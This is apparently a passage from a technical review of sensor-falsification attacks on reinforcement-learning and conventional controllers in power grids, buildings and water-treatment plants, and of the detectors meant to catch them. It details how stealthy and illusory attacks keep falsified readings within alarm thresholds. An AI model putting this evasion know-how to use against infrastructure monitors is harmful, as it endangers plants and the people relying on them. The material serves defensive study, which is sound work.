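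The method detects more attacks when its predictions are more accurate. Lin and colleagues found this in the game Pong when they repeated the test with predictors trained for between 40,000 and 640,000 steps. They trained each predictor on a million frames of a game with fixed rules, and expected unconstrained physical settings to be much harder to predict. Their attacker did not know about the check. They argued that an attacker who did would have to start tampering earlier, to mislead the predictor as well, and would be easier to detect. Later work on falsified sequences, described below, gives reason to doubt this.

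A simpler version raises an alarm whenever the policy would choose different actions for the predicted and actual readings. If the prediction is exact, this catches every flip, but noise also triggers the alarm each time it flips the action. That happens in 0.003% of decisions at a margin of 4 and in 6.7% at a margin of 1.5, where it amounts to about 5,800 times a day at one decision a second. An exact prediction would also make the alarm unnecessary, since the controller could act on the prediction.

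### Evidence that builds up over time

A lasting error leaves some evidence in every reading. Suppose an attacker shifts only one sensor's readings, by 0.4σ. An alarm limit at 3.09σ would then be exceeded in 0.36% of readings, compared with 0.1% without the shift, and nobody would notice the difference at first. But if the noise is independent over time, 100 successive readings contain as much evidence as one reading from each of 100 sensors. A test on their average detects the shift 82% of the time.

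A sequential test tracks how much more probable the readings are with the shift than without it, and can stop as soon as that ratio is high enough instead of waiting for a fixed number of readings. When the shift is present, each reading raises the natural logarithm of the ratio by 0.4²/2 = 0.08 on average. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 has a logarithm of 6.9, so reaching it takes roughly 90 readings. A cumulative test tuned to the same shift, which adds r − 0.2σ at each reading and has a threshold of about 21σ, detects the shift after about 100 readings on average. At one reading a second, it raises one false alarm a day.

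Evidence accumulates much faster when every sensor carries part of the error. At a margin of 1.5, a cumulative test on D that gives one false alarm a day needs about nine readings to detect the perturbation, although a test on a single reading detects it only 6% of the time. By then the action has flipped four or five times. Nine seconds of wrong commands barely change the charge of a large battery but are more than enough for a balanced pendulum to fall.

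Cumulative tests limit how long an attack can last, but they do little against a brief one, such as an attack that needs to change the controller's action only once. A single perturbed reading adds about 0.75 to this cumulative sum, and the threshold is about 6.5. If the change comes when the controller cannot undo it, such as when a tank is nearly full, the damage is complete before the sum has risen noticeably.

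*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found the same contrast in simulated control of electricity demand. Perturbed readings differed clearly from normal ones over a time series, but detecting a small number of them would require a high-confidence model of normal data. The need to evade detection also limited the size of the perturbations, and therefore the harm they did. *OT-DETECT* (2026) proved an upper limit on the average delay between the start of an attack and the alarm, without requiring full knowledge of the noise distribution. This limit grows in proportion to the alarm threshold, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also raises the limit on the delay.

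### Falsified readings that look like a normal run

The calculations so far assume that the correct readings are known. In a working control loop, the check has to estimate them from earlier readings, which an attacker may also have altered.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-step example of an attack that the check cannot detect. A system starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The attacker always reports state 1 as state 2, and reports state 2 as state 1 half the time. The controller still receives a reading of state 1 in a third of cases and state 2 in two thirds, so the total variation distance between the distributions of normal and attacked readings is zero. But the reading is wrong in two thirds of cases.

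This is consistent with the limit on flips, because the attack leaves the overall frequency of each action unchanged. But the controller now takes actions that no longer suit the state it is in. If the check had access to the true state, the limit would apply within each state separately, but here the check doesn't have that access.

Franzmeyer and colleagues extended the idea to whole sequences of readings. An illusory attack reduces the controller's reward as much as possible while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal and attacked sequences below a chosen value. They tested it in simulation on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged hopper. Their check combined a learned model of the plant with a cumulative test that raised a false alarm in about 3% of normal runs. The table gives their results for an ℓ2 budget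 of 0.2, with each observation scaled by its largest value.

| Task | Reward without attack | Reward under ordinary attack | Ordinary attacks detected | Reward under illusory attack | Illusory attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 1.6% |

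Attacks that stayed hidden usually had less effect, though only slightly less in CartPole. A stricter version, in which the attacked sequences have exactly the normal distribution, set off the alarm at the false-alarm rate. With a larger budget of 1, it still cut the CartPole reward to 30, but lowered the hopper's only from 958 to 679. In a study, ten people watched videos of the pendulum and CartPole. They called 81–83% of the ordinary attacks suspicious, compared with 32% of the illusory attacks and 34% of the normal runs.

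These budgets are not in units of sensor noise, so the experiment tested how well errors match the expected motion, not whether they are small. It also tested two ways of making policies more robust, which were randomized smoothing, which averages the policy's output over noisy copies of each reading, and training against an attacker. At the larger budget, these improved performance under ordinary attacks by only 15% and 8% on average. The experiment did not test either method against illusory attacks. Smoothing should help little against the strict version of these attacks, because the plant could have produced each false sequence, and even a smooth policy should respond to it as if it were real.

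### Why a faster control loop can be more exposed

Khazraei and colleagues asked when an attacker can push a plant arbitrarily far from its target without any detector noticing. They call an attack stealthy if no detector, at any time after it begins, has a detection rate more than a chosen small amount above its false-alarm rate. To guarantee this, they bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL between the full attacked and normal records and use

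TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

To limit a detector's advantage to at most one percentage point, the divergence over the entire record has to stay below about 0.0001. An earlier definition allowed the divergence to grow steadily over time, so a detector that ran long enough would have caught the attack.

The analysis assumes an attacker who knows the plant's dynamics and can falsify both the camera images and the other sensor readings. The false readings show the plant staying near its target while the real plant drifts away. At first, they differ slightly from normal readings. The controller corrects this difference as it would any disturbance, so the evidence of tampering stops growing, and it stops sooner if the controller converges faster. Meanwhile, if the plant is unstable without control, its real deviation grows on its own, and a more unstable plant becomes unsafe sooner.

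Fast convergence is normally a sign of good control, but here it makes an attack easier to hide. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so a slower loop is not necessarily safe. The researchers expect a plant that is stable without control to be better protected, but they leave the formal analysis to future work.

The conditions depend on how quickly the policy's slope changes from one reading to another. They are easiest to meet for a linear controller, whose slope never changes. Smoothing a policy therefore doesn't stop this attack, because the policy is responding sensibly to readings that don't describe the actual plant.

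The simulations used two controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning. One balanced a pendulum using camera images and an angular velocity sensor, with a chi-squared test as the check. The attacks drove the pendulum into an unsafe region. The residuals stayed at their normal level in some runs, and grew when the attacker had a poorer estimate of the pendulum's true state. The constants the paper reports for this case don't appear to satisfy its theorem, because one term is at least 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066, which exceeds the 0.057 limit on the sum. The theorem therefore may not cover the pendulum result, which is better treated as experimental evidence.

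The other controller kept a car in its lane at 25 metres per second. Khazraei and colleagues ran a chi-squared test and a CUSUM, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Across 1,000 runs the car left the centre of the lane, and the average number of alarms from both tests was the same as before the attack.

The errors in these readings can grow to many times σ while the residuals stay small, because the check's predictions follow the false readings. A limit on residuals therefore doesn't exclude such attacks, though a budget for the errors in units of σ would. The attacker must control enough of the sensors, and one independent position reading that the attacker cannot alter would reveal the car's drift. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) derives related conditions for nonlinear plants without assuming any particular detector.

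### Recent limits for power grids and model-free controllers

The control centre of a power grid estimates the grid's voltages from its measurements, then checks the residual, which is the mismatch between the measurements and the estimate. Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* why this check misses a class of errors. With m measurements and n unknown quantities, the chi-squared test has only m − n degrees of freedom. False data that match another physically possible state of the grid fit that state as well as real data would, so the residual stays at its normal size.

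In the 100-sensor example, each sensor had its own exact prediction. If the 100 readings were instead used to estimate 26 unknown quantities, the number in the smallest grid that Xiao and Weng tested, errors in 26 of the 100 directions would not change the residuals. A policy that responds to the state of the grid is likely to be sensitive to errors in exactly those directions, so even a directional test might not detect them.

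Xiao and Weng generated false data for simulated grids with 14 to 200 nodes, using past measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations but not each grid's parameters. Measurement noise had a standard deviation of 2%. They set false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, and at every setting the false data passed both the chi-squared test and a learned detector at least as often as normal data should. At a 5% false-alarm rate, for example, at least 95% of the false measurements passed.

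The study has no controller in the loop, and the limit on detection applies to tests that judge one set of measurements at a time. A check over time could still detect that the grid's apparent state changed too quickly. A smoother policy would react less to each unit of false change, but the residual test does not limit how large that change can be. A policy made insensitive to the false change would also be insensitive to real changes of the same kind.

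Some controllers have no model of the plant from which to predict readings. For these, *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) bases a check on the controller's learned Q-values. After each step, the check subtracts the reward and the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value of the chosen action. The difference should average close to zero over many visits to the same state and action. The attacker in the paper observes the plant to learn a model of it, then takes over the plant and sends the controller readings that follow the model.

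If every Q-value is within η of its true value, the average difference in normal operation is at most (1 + γ)η, where γ is the discount factor, and the check uses this as its threshold. Let Φ_min be the smallest error, over all states and actions, that the attacker's model makes in the expected reward plus discounted future value. The check is guaranteed to detect the attack without false alarms, given enough readings, only if

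Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)η

The controller must have learned the plant more accurately than the attacker has. If the attacker is active for only a fraction ν of the time, νΦ_min replaces Φ_min. An attack that runs a tenth of the time therefore requires the controller's Q-values to be ten times as accurate.

The training that the controller needs grows in proportion to the attacker's learning time, and Rani and Franceschetti prove that no detection method can improve on proportional growth. Their simulation, a random walk over eleven positions with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, confirmed the proportional growth. The constant of proportionality can be very large, though, because it contains the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for the simulation's γ of 0.4 and about 4 million for a γ of 0.99. A smooth policy offers no protection in this setting, because the attacker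 replaces the controller's commands as well as its readings.

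## Simulation studies of learned controllers in power grids and buildings

Since 2021, researchers have used power-grid simulators to feed false readings to learned controllers and observe the effect on voltages and power lines. They have tested controllers for voltage, batteries, emergency load shedding and line switching. The outcomes range from almost no change to a line overloaded for hours, depending largely on how much the controller's possible actions differ and how large an error each study allowed.

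### Random and crafted errors in voltage control

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) compares crafted sensor errors with random ones under the same size limit, 0.05 on normalized readings. The researchers simulated a toy grid with six buses (the points where lines, generators and loads meet) and a standard test grid with 39. They trained neural-network policies with two common algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). They also tested model predictive control, which calculates the best action at each step from a simplified model of the grid instead of using a learned policy. Each controller sets the power of generators, inverters and batteries, and loses reward for wasted energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. The table gives average rewards over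 200 test samples, with their standard deviations.

| Grid | Controller | No error | Random error | Crafted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus | Predictive control | −0.67 ± 0.9 | −0.71 ± 0.9 | −0.73 ± 0.9 |
| 6-bus | PPO | −0.13 ± 1.2 | −3.11 ± 4.2 | −5.91 ± 5.0 |
| 6-bus | A2C | −0.31 ± 0.6 | −0.76 ± 1.1 | −3.06 ± 1.4 |
| 39-bus | Predictive control | −1.41 ± 0.7 | −1.55 ± 0.8 | −2.44 ± 0.9 |
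| 39-bus | PPO | −2.91 ± 1.1 | −1.72 ± 1.8 | −15.44 ± 12.5 |
| 39-bus | A2C | −1.42 ± 1.0 | −2.22 ± 2.1 | −8.21 ± 6.1 |

On the six-bus grid, crafted errors barely changed the performance of predictive control but turned the PPO policy from the best of the three controllers into the worst. Random errors did about half as much damage to the PPO policy, so it would do badly on any grid with sensors that noisy, even without an attacker. The difference between crafted and random errors was larger for the A2C policy, whose reward fell six times as much under crafted errors as under random ones on the small grid and more than eight times as much on the large one.

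The standard deviations are often as large as the averages, so results for individual samples overlap a good deal. But if the 200 samples are independent, the PPO averages of −3.11 and −5.91 have standard errors of only about 0.30 and 0.35, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 39-bus results are harder to interpret. Without sensor errors, the PPO policy scored only half as well as predictive control on this grid, and random errors improved its score, which suggests that its training had not worked well. Crafted errors also lowered predictive control's score on this grid.

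In another test on the six-bus grid, the false readings were designed to load one line to its limit. The PPO policy responded by charging a battery during peak demand, and the line was overloaded for more than eight of the test's 24 hours.

Shereen, Kazari and Dán found the opposite ranking in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control* (2023). They simulated a microgrid, a small network that can run disconnected from the main grid, with four generators. Each generator had its own learned policy, which read the local voltage and frequency at the current and previous steps and set a voltage target. An attacker could shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal 380 volts and each frequency reading by up to 0.6 hertz. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning pushed the voltage 16.6% away from nominal under the predictive controller, compared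 with 6.8% under the policies trained with A2C and 4.8% under those trained with PPO. The deviation was 13.3% under a version of the predictive controller that ignores extreme readings from neighbouring generators.

The two studies use the term "predictive control" for quite different controllers. The microgrid controller steadily corrects its target in proportion to the deviations it reads, so a false deviation directly changes the target. The controller in the earlier study solves an optimization problem using a model of the grid. The microgrid policies also have only four inputs each, so an attacker has little to coordinate (√4 = 2).

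Shereen and colleagues probably didn't find the most damaging errors. An attack trained on the predictive controller pushed the voltage under the PPO policy 6.6% from nominal, further than the attack trained on PPO itself. They also tried random errors, which harmed the predictive controller more than the trained attacks harmed the learned policies. But these errors ranged from zero up to the limit, so they shifted each reading by half the limit on average, whereas ordinary sensor noise would average out.

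### A battery with 20 charging levels

A policy can change nearly all its actions and still do its job. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) trained policies to run the battery of one simulated house over a year, using data from a Californian study of home solar power. The policy has 31 inputs, including current and forecast weather, the electricity price, the household's demand and the battery's charge. A PPO policy chose from 20 levels of charging and discharging. It lowered an index of electricity drawn from the grid to 0.88, where 1 is the value for a house without a learned controller.

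Crafted errors then changed about 99% of the policy's actions, but the index rose only to 0.91. Most of these flips moved the battery to a slightly faster or slower rate. Neighbouring rates have almost the same value, so under the bound on the value lost to a flip, these changes matter little. Demand did become more uneven, though, as the index for daily peaks rose from 0.89 to 0.96 and the one for hour-to-hour swings rose from 1.09 to 1.27.

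The researchers next designed errors of at most 0.05 on each input to turn charging into discharging, or the reverse. They tested these on the discrete PPO policy and on a continuous policy trained with another algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC).

| Policy | Aim of the errors | Steps with charging reversed | Consumption index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous (SAC) | Any change | 27% | 1.02 |
| Continuous (SAC) | Reversal | 95.7% | 1.24 |
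| Discrete (PPO) | Any change | 4.2% | 0.89 |
| Discrete (PPO) | Reversal | 26.1% | 0.96 |

With reversals at nearly every step, the house drew 24% more electricity than it would have without a learned controller, and its daily peaks almost doubled. The discrete policy still saved electricity under the same budget.

To find out whether the training algorithm or the set of actions made the difference, Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained a continuous PPO policy. Under a smaller error budget, crafted errors raised the consumption index by 0.104 for continuous PPO, 0.085 for SAC and 0.025 for discrete PPO, so the set of actions appears to make the difference. A likely reason is that a small error can push a continuous output across zero, whereas an error just large enough to change a discrete policy's action usually moves it to a neighbouring level. The comparison isn't perfectly matched,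 because continuous PPO needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward. The discrete policy's hour-to-hour swings, however, grew slightly more than those of SAC.

Random errors had no significant effect on the discrete policy's electricity use, even with a budget of 0.2. They needed almost ten times the budget to change as many actions as did errors crafted by an attacker who had seen only the policy's past readings and actions. Coordinating the errors gave roughly the advantage that theory predicts, which is a factor of √d, or about 5.6 for 31 inputs.

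### Load shedding and line switching

When voltage stays low after a fault, disconnecting some customers can keep power on for the rest. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) tested learned policies for this on the 39-bus grid. The policies track the voltage at four buses and the load still connected at three of them over the last few time steps, then decide how much load to disconnect at those three. Voltages must recover to 95% of nominal within four seconds.

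Errors with an average size of 0.06, crafted only to change the action of a continuous SAC policy, cut its average reward from −2,301 to between −5,719 and −9,539. The share of time in which voltages lagged behind the recovery standard rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. Errors of the same average size, crafted to stop the policy from shedding any load, cut the reward to between −17,202 and −27,158, and voltages lagged behind the standard 27–39% of the time. As with the battery, the harm depended more on which action replaced the right one than on whether the action changed.

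An error of 0.06 in a voltage reading can make a bus at 89% of nominal voltage appear to have recovered to 95%. A hand-written rule with a cut-off at 95% would also misclassify the bus. Wan and colleagues did not test such a rule or random errors for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the problem comes from the learned policy and how much from the difficulty of the task.

Errors crafted for the SAC policy also harmed two other policies, making the average reward about 8.5 times as negative for a discrete policy and 3.7 times for a continuous one. This is the reverse of the result for the battery. The reason may be that the discrete policy could only shed nothing or 20% of the load at each bus, so any error that changed its action at a bus changed it by the full 20%. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

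Wan and colleagues then tried to repair the inputs. Before each decision, their program replaces the newest set of readings with the set from the recent window that differs most from it. Under the most damaging errors, this improved the reward from −27,158 to −8,709 and cut the time below standard from 39% to 16%. Without an attack, it made the reward about 5% worse. The method relies on attackers concentrating on the newest readings. The researchers argue that an attacker who spread the errors evenly over the window would do less damage.

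Line switching offers a large set of discrete actions, since operators can reroute power by connecting lines and buses in many combinations. Chen, Arnold and colleagues trained a score-based policy for this task in 2021. Random errors lowered its average reward from 202 to 169, and crafted errors lowered it to 42. They found that the highest-scoring actions had very similar scores, so errors could easily change which action the policy chose. The policy was also weak without errors, keeping the grid running for an average of only 18 steps. They report a standard deviation of 495 for an average of 14.4 steps over 200 samples, which is impossible. Because no run can last fewer than zero steps, the standard deviation can't exceed about 204.

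A more recent test of line switching found much less damage from the same kind of error, despite a larger perturbation budget. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested an existing learned policy for relieving overloaded lines on a 14-bus grid, in runs of up to 8,064 steps. It counted how often false readings changed the policy's action and scored how similar the new action was to the old one, where 1 means identical.

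| Source of errors | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of the new action |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, new one in 20% of steps | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random faults, new one in every step | 33.7 | 0.004 |
| Crafted errors of up to 10% at every step | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The crafted errors changed the fewest actions, the replacement actions were the mildest, and the policy kept more than 90% of its reward and running time. This doesn't show that random errors are worse than crafted ones of equal size, because a fifth of the random faults set a reading to zero and each fault lasted half an hour on average. The trained attacker cut reward and running time to below 30% of normal, but it could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple check would detect.

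### The budgets in units of sensor noise

Whether any of these errors could go undetected by an alarm depends on how accurate grid instruments are. Manufacturers sell the transformers that feed voltage and current meters by accuracy class. Under the international standard IEC 61869, a class 0.5 transformer may be wrong by at most 0.5% at its rated voltage or current, and a class 0.2 transformer by at most 0.2%. At a twentieth of the rated current, the limit for a class 0.5 current transformer rises to 1.5%. These limits include constant errors as well as random ones, so they aren't standard deviations. The meter and the communication link add further errors.

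Simulations usually assume somewhat noisier readings. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) set σ at 1% of each quantity's nominal value and also tried 0.5% to 3%, while Xiao and Weng used 2%. The table converts each budget using a σ of 1%, assuming the researchers scaled readings so that 1 is the nominal value or the full range. The figures would halve with a σ of 2% and double if measured against the 0.5% limit of a class 0.5 transformer. The last row covers Zhang's September 2026 study, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*.

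| Study | Budget per reading | In units of σ | Random errors with the same budget | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Arnold and colleagues | 0.05 | 5 | Yes | None |
| Wan and colleagues | 0.06 on average | 6 | No | None |
| Shereen and colleagues | 0.1 (voltage) | 10 | Yes, but one-sided | None |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | 0.05, then 0.03 | 5, then 3 | Yes | Tests on a full year of readings |
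| Tjhay and colleagues | 0.1 | 10 | No | None |
| Zhang | 0.1 | 10 | No | Disagreement between networks |

None of the six studies clearly tested errors smaller than real sensor noise. If a reading can be predicted almost exactly, a check with a 3σ limit misses a 5σ error only about 2% of the time, where σ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise. These attacks also altered many readings at once, which gives such a check more chances to detect them.

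The study by Chen, Arnold and colleagues is a possible exception, because they describe their budget both as a limit on each reading and as an ℓ2 length. If 0.05 is the length of the whole perturbation, a policy with 100 readings would have errors of only 0.5% in each, or half of σ. That is close to the 100-sensor example, in which an alarm on the combined residuals usually does not trigger. The conversion for Wan and colleagues is uncertain for a similar reason, because they define the size of an error as an ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, but call it an average. If 0.06 is the sum over at least seven readings, each moved by less than 1σ on average.

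Four of the studies ran no detector. Chen, Arnold and colleagues assumed that a tight enough limit on the errors would keep them undetected. Tjhay and colleagues took their 10% limit from a 2021 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which they cite for the claim that the grid's check cannot detect errors up to that size. But Xiao and Weng showed that the check misses false data of any size that satisfy the power-flow equations. Yet it can detect errors much smaller than 10% that don't satisfy them. None of the four studies required its errors to satisfy the equations.

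For the battery, the conversion is less useful for judging whether errors would be detected. An error of 3 percentage points in the charge level would be easy to detect, but a check can't predict the next hour's weather or household demand nearly as well as it can predict the charge level. The alarm threshold for those inputs therefore has to allow for forecast errors much larger than instrument noise.

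### Detectors tested on false data

Broda-Milian and colleagues reduced the errors they allowed until the false readings looked plausible. They allowed changes of up to 0.03 in most inputs, almost none in the house's net consumption, and none in the clock, the calendar or the solar output. They also kept every altered input within its normal range, because the earlier errors had produced impossible values such as negative sunlight. This restriction alone removed more than a third of the harm. The remaining harm was the 0.085 rise in the SAC policy's consumption index given above.

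They then tested whether a year of altered readings came from the same distribution as the original year. As a baseline, they randomly split each day's hours into two halves and compared the halves, repeating this 100 times. The altered readings passed because they differed from the originals by less than the two halves differed from each other in any of the 100 splits. The test was lenient, though, because the altered year is a near-copy of the original, while the two halves contain different hours.

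The same test, applied to the changes from one hour to the next, did distinguish the two years, with a probability of practically zero that the changes came from one distribution. Yet 97.6% of the individual changes were within the normal range. Neither test could serve as an alarm during operation, because both use the true readings for comparison.

Zhang's check uses the policy's training instead of a model of the plant. Several neural networks estimate the future rewards of the policy's chosen action, and strong disagreement among them suggests that the readings are unlike those seen in training. Zhang tested the check on a 20-kilovolt grid and a low-voltage grid with 907 buses. On the first, both Gaussian noise and crafted errors increased the disagreement, and crafted errors generally increased it more when the attacker knew the neural networks.

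The noise, however, had a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1.0, while the crafted errors were limited to 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show what effect coordinating the errors has when they are the same size as the noise. The paper doesn't give a scale for the readings. If 1 means the nominal voltage, even the weaker noise is fifty times as large as noise with a standard deviation of 1%. The paper reports disagreement scores, lost reward and violated limits, but not how often the controller changed its action.

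Zhang tested detection on the low-voltage network under a mix of abnormal conditions that also included unusual demand and weather. At a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal cases, the best version of the disagreement check gave false alarms in 5.8% of normal cases, about the same as the 5.9% for a simple method that measures how unusual the inputs are. Disagreement was much better at identifying the harmful cases. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while those of four simpler methods were slightly negative.

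When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimizer takes over from the policy. At one threshold, the optimizer took over in 76% of test runs, which removed 94% of the policy's excess violations of grid limits in the critical cases. At a less sensitive threshold, it took over in 62% of runs and removed 88%. The optimizer also works from the state of the grid, so it would need unfalsified readings.

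A check on residuals can also test for values that are too small. Liu and colleagues showed in October 2026 that some false data leave smaller residuals than real measurements do. An attacker can train a neural network on past measurements and then replace the real readings with the network's output. Because the network is trained to minimize the average squared error, it learns the predictable part of the measurements and leaves out most of the sensor noise. The false readings therefore fit the power-flow equations more closely than real readings do. On a 14-bus grid, the chi-squared statistic had a median of 40.2 for normal readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for three kinds of false data.

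The standard test raises an alarm only when the statistic is too high. Liu and colleagues made the test two-sided by adding a lower limit, and set both limits from normal data. Across the three attacks and two grids, the standard test caught 1–5% of the false data and the two-sided test 89–99%, with false alarms in about 4% of normal samples. They repeated one attack on the 14-bus grid under different kinds of noise. The standard test caught at most 5.5% of the false data, while the two-sided test caught at least 97.7% when the noise was Gaussian and 70–88% when it was heavy-tailed, uniform or correlated between sensors.

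A false-alarm rate of 4% would be too high for many control rooms, but it could be reduced. Under Gaussian noise, a total rate of 0.1% would move the lower limit on the 14-bus grid from 25 to about 17.5, which is still above the median for all three attacks. An attacker could respond by adding realistic noise to the network's output, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. Unusually small residuals may also explain why Xiao and Weng's false data passed the chi-squared test at least as often as normal data should.

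The study has no learned controller, and its attacks replace the readings entirely. The controller studies add errors to real readings, which keep their noise, so the residuals don't become less noisy. Such errors raise the chi-squared statistic on average, as in the 100-sensor example, so an alarm for values below a lower limit would trigger less often than in normal operation.

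## Measurements from test plants and operating facilities

Few of the simulated grid studies ran an alarm while testing sensor errors. In 2016, Urbina and colleagues measured how far an attacker can push a plant without triggering an alarm, using a water-treatment testbed, recordings from a US water utility and a simulated power grid. All of their controllers were conventional. Companies have since used learned controllers to run real equipment, but their published results mostly concern energy use and safe operation, not small sensor errors.

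### Measuring damage instead of detection

Engineers often judge an alarm by its detection rate, the share of staged attacks it catches at a given false-alarm rate. Urbina and colleagues argue that this measure is useless against an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold. Such an attacker keeps every error just small enough to avoid an alarm, so the detection rate is zero at any threshold. Lowering the threshold still reduces the damage, because it forces the attacker to use smaller errors.

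They therefore compare checks by two other quantities. One is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause in something that matters for safety, such as the level of a tank. The other is the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate by running the check on normal data and dividing the running time by the number of alarms. If two checks raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less deviation.

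Early trials on the testbed's acidity control show why the detection rate can mislead. A CUSUM detector with a 1% false-alarm probability caught every attack tried at first, including several random ones. Later attacks that accounted for the detector's threshold made the water dangerously acidic without triggering an alarm.

### What each test leaves open

Under a stateless test, every reading can differ from its prediction by almost the full threshold without triggering an alarm. Under a CUSUM test, large differences go undetected only until the running sum reaches its threshold. After that, any difference larger than the noise allowance b triggers an alarm.

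These small differences can add up. A check might predict a tank's next level by adding the expected inflow to the last reading it received. If that reading was false, the prediction starts from the false value, and the next reading can be wrong by a little more. The table shows this for a stateless test with a threshold of 3σ and a CUSUM with b = 1σ and a threshold of 10σ. It assumes that the attacker replaces the readings outright, so noise adds nothing to the residual.

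| Readings since the attack began | Largest total error under the stateless test | Largest total error under the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3σ | 11σ |
| 5 | 15σ | 15σ |
| 20 | 60σ | 30σ |
| 100 | 300σ | 110σ |

In a long attack, the CUSUM cuts the error's growth rate to a third but doesn't stop the growth. For a single reading, it is a weaker test than the stateless limit, because one jump of 11σ only just brings the sum to its alarm threshold. One such reading could flip a policy's action, so an engineer who adds a CUSUM should also keep the stateless limit. With both tests running, the smaller figure in each row applies.

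### The acid pump

The testbed is a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. One stage controls acidity by adding hydrochloric acid. The controller turns the acid pump on when the sensor reads above pH 7.05 and off when it reads below 6.95. Although this rule is hand-written rather than learned, a tiny sensor error can also change its action. If the pump is off and the true pH is 7.049, a reading that is 0.002 too high makes the controller turn the pump on.

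The gap between the two limits keeps noise from switching the pump back and forth. Suppose the sensor has a σ of 0.02 and the true pH is 7.00. With a single limit at 7.00, half the readings would fall on each side, and the pump would change state at about every second reading. With the two limits, the pump changes state only when the error reaches 0.05, or 2.5σ, which happens in about 0.6% of readings.

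The gap between the pump's on and off limits gives no protection against a constant error. If the sensor reads 0.04 too high, the pump switches on and off at a true pH 0.04 lower than intended. That hardly matters here, because the acid acts only after a delay and the pH normally swings well beyond both limits. With one sensor and two fixed limits, the engineer can also work out in advance what an error of any size will do, which is much harder for a neural network with dozens of inputs. A learned policy has no such gap unless its inputs include its own previous action or an engineer adds a rule to create one.

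A pH below 5 would damage the plant's filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes. Urbina and colleagues ran ten undetected attacks on the pH reading, averaging four minutes each, against checks based on three models of the process. An attacker would need more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5 under the most detailed nonlinear model, but less than three under a simpler nonlinear model or a linear one. None of the models prevented this indefinitely. The checks in this comparison raised a false alarm at least about once every two minutes, while an operator can manage only about one alarm every five minutes. Raising the threshold enough to make the alarms manageable would let an attacker alter the reading more without being detected.

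### The water tank

The level of a tank is easier to predict, because it depends only on the inflow, the outflow and the tank's area. In the testbed, the controller closes the inlet when the level reads 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause a spill, an attacker therefore has to make the sensor read 0.3 metres too low.

Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, and counted false alarms over eight hours of normal operation. With the stateless test, attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. A CUSUM test with about 170 minutes between false alarms prevented the spill.

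The average of 170 minutes between false alarms is rough, because it implies only about three in eight hours. If false alarms occur at random, that count is consistent with a true average anywhere from 55 minutes to 13 hours. One false alarm every 170 minutes is tolerable for a single tank, but a hundred such checks would produce about 35 an hour, roughly three times what an operator can manage.

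The tank result also doesn't prove that a CUSUM can always prevent a spill. The researchers set b to 0.002, with one reading a second. If b is in metres and each prediction starts from the last reading, an error that grew by b at every step would reach 0.3 metres in 150 seconds without adding to the sum. Either the 20 attacks did not include the worst case, or the predictions relied on more than the last reading.

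An attacker with more time can use smaller steps. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulated a chemical reactor whose level reading drifted slowly from the true level. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the drift began, and a chi-squared test never raised an alarm. They propose warning operators whenever such an attack could succeed, instead of trying to detect the attack itself. Their program calculates how far the real state could be from the readings without an alarm, and whether the plant could reach an unsafe state from there. The warning gives operators time to collect evidence or take precautions, though it doesn't mean that an attack is under way.

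### Recordings from a water utility

Normal data from a working utility give a more realistic count of false alarms than a testbed or simulation, although researchers could not attack the utility for an experiment. Urbina and colleagues recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large US water facility with over 100 controllers. About 92% of the signals never changed, and only 3% varied continuously. They calculated how far an undetected attack could shift the continuous signals' readings in ten minutes. The possible shift was again smaller with the CUSUM than with the stateless test for the same time between false alarms.

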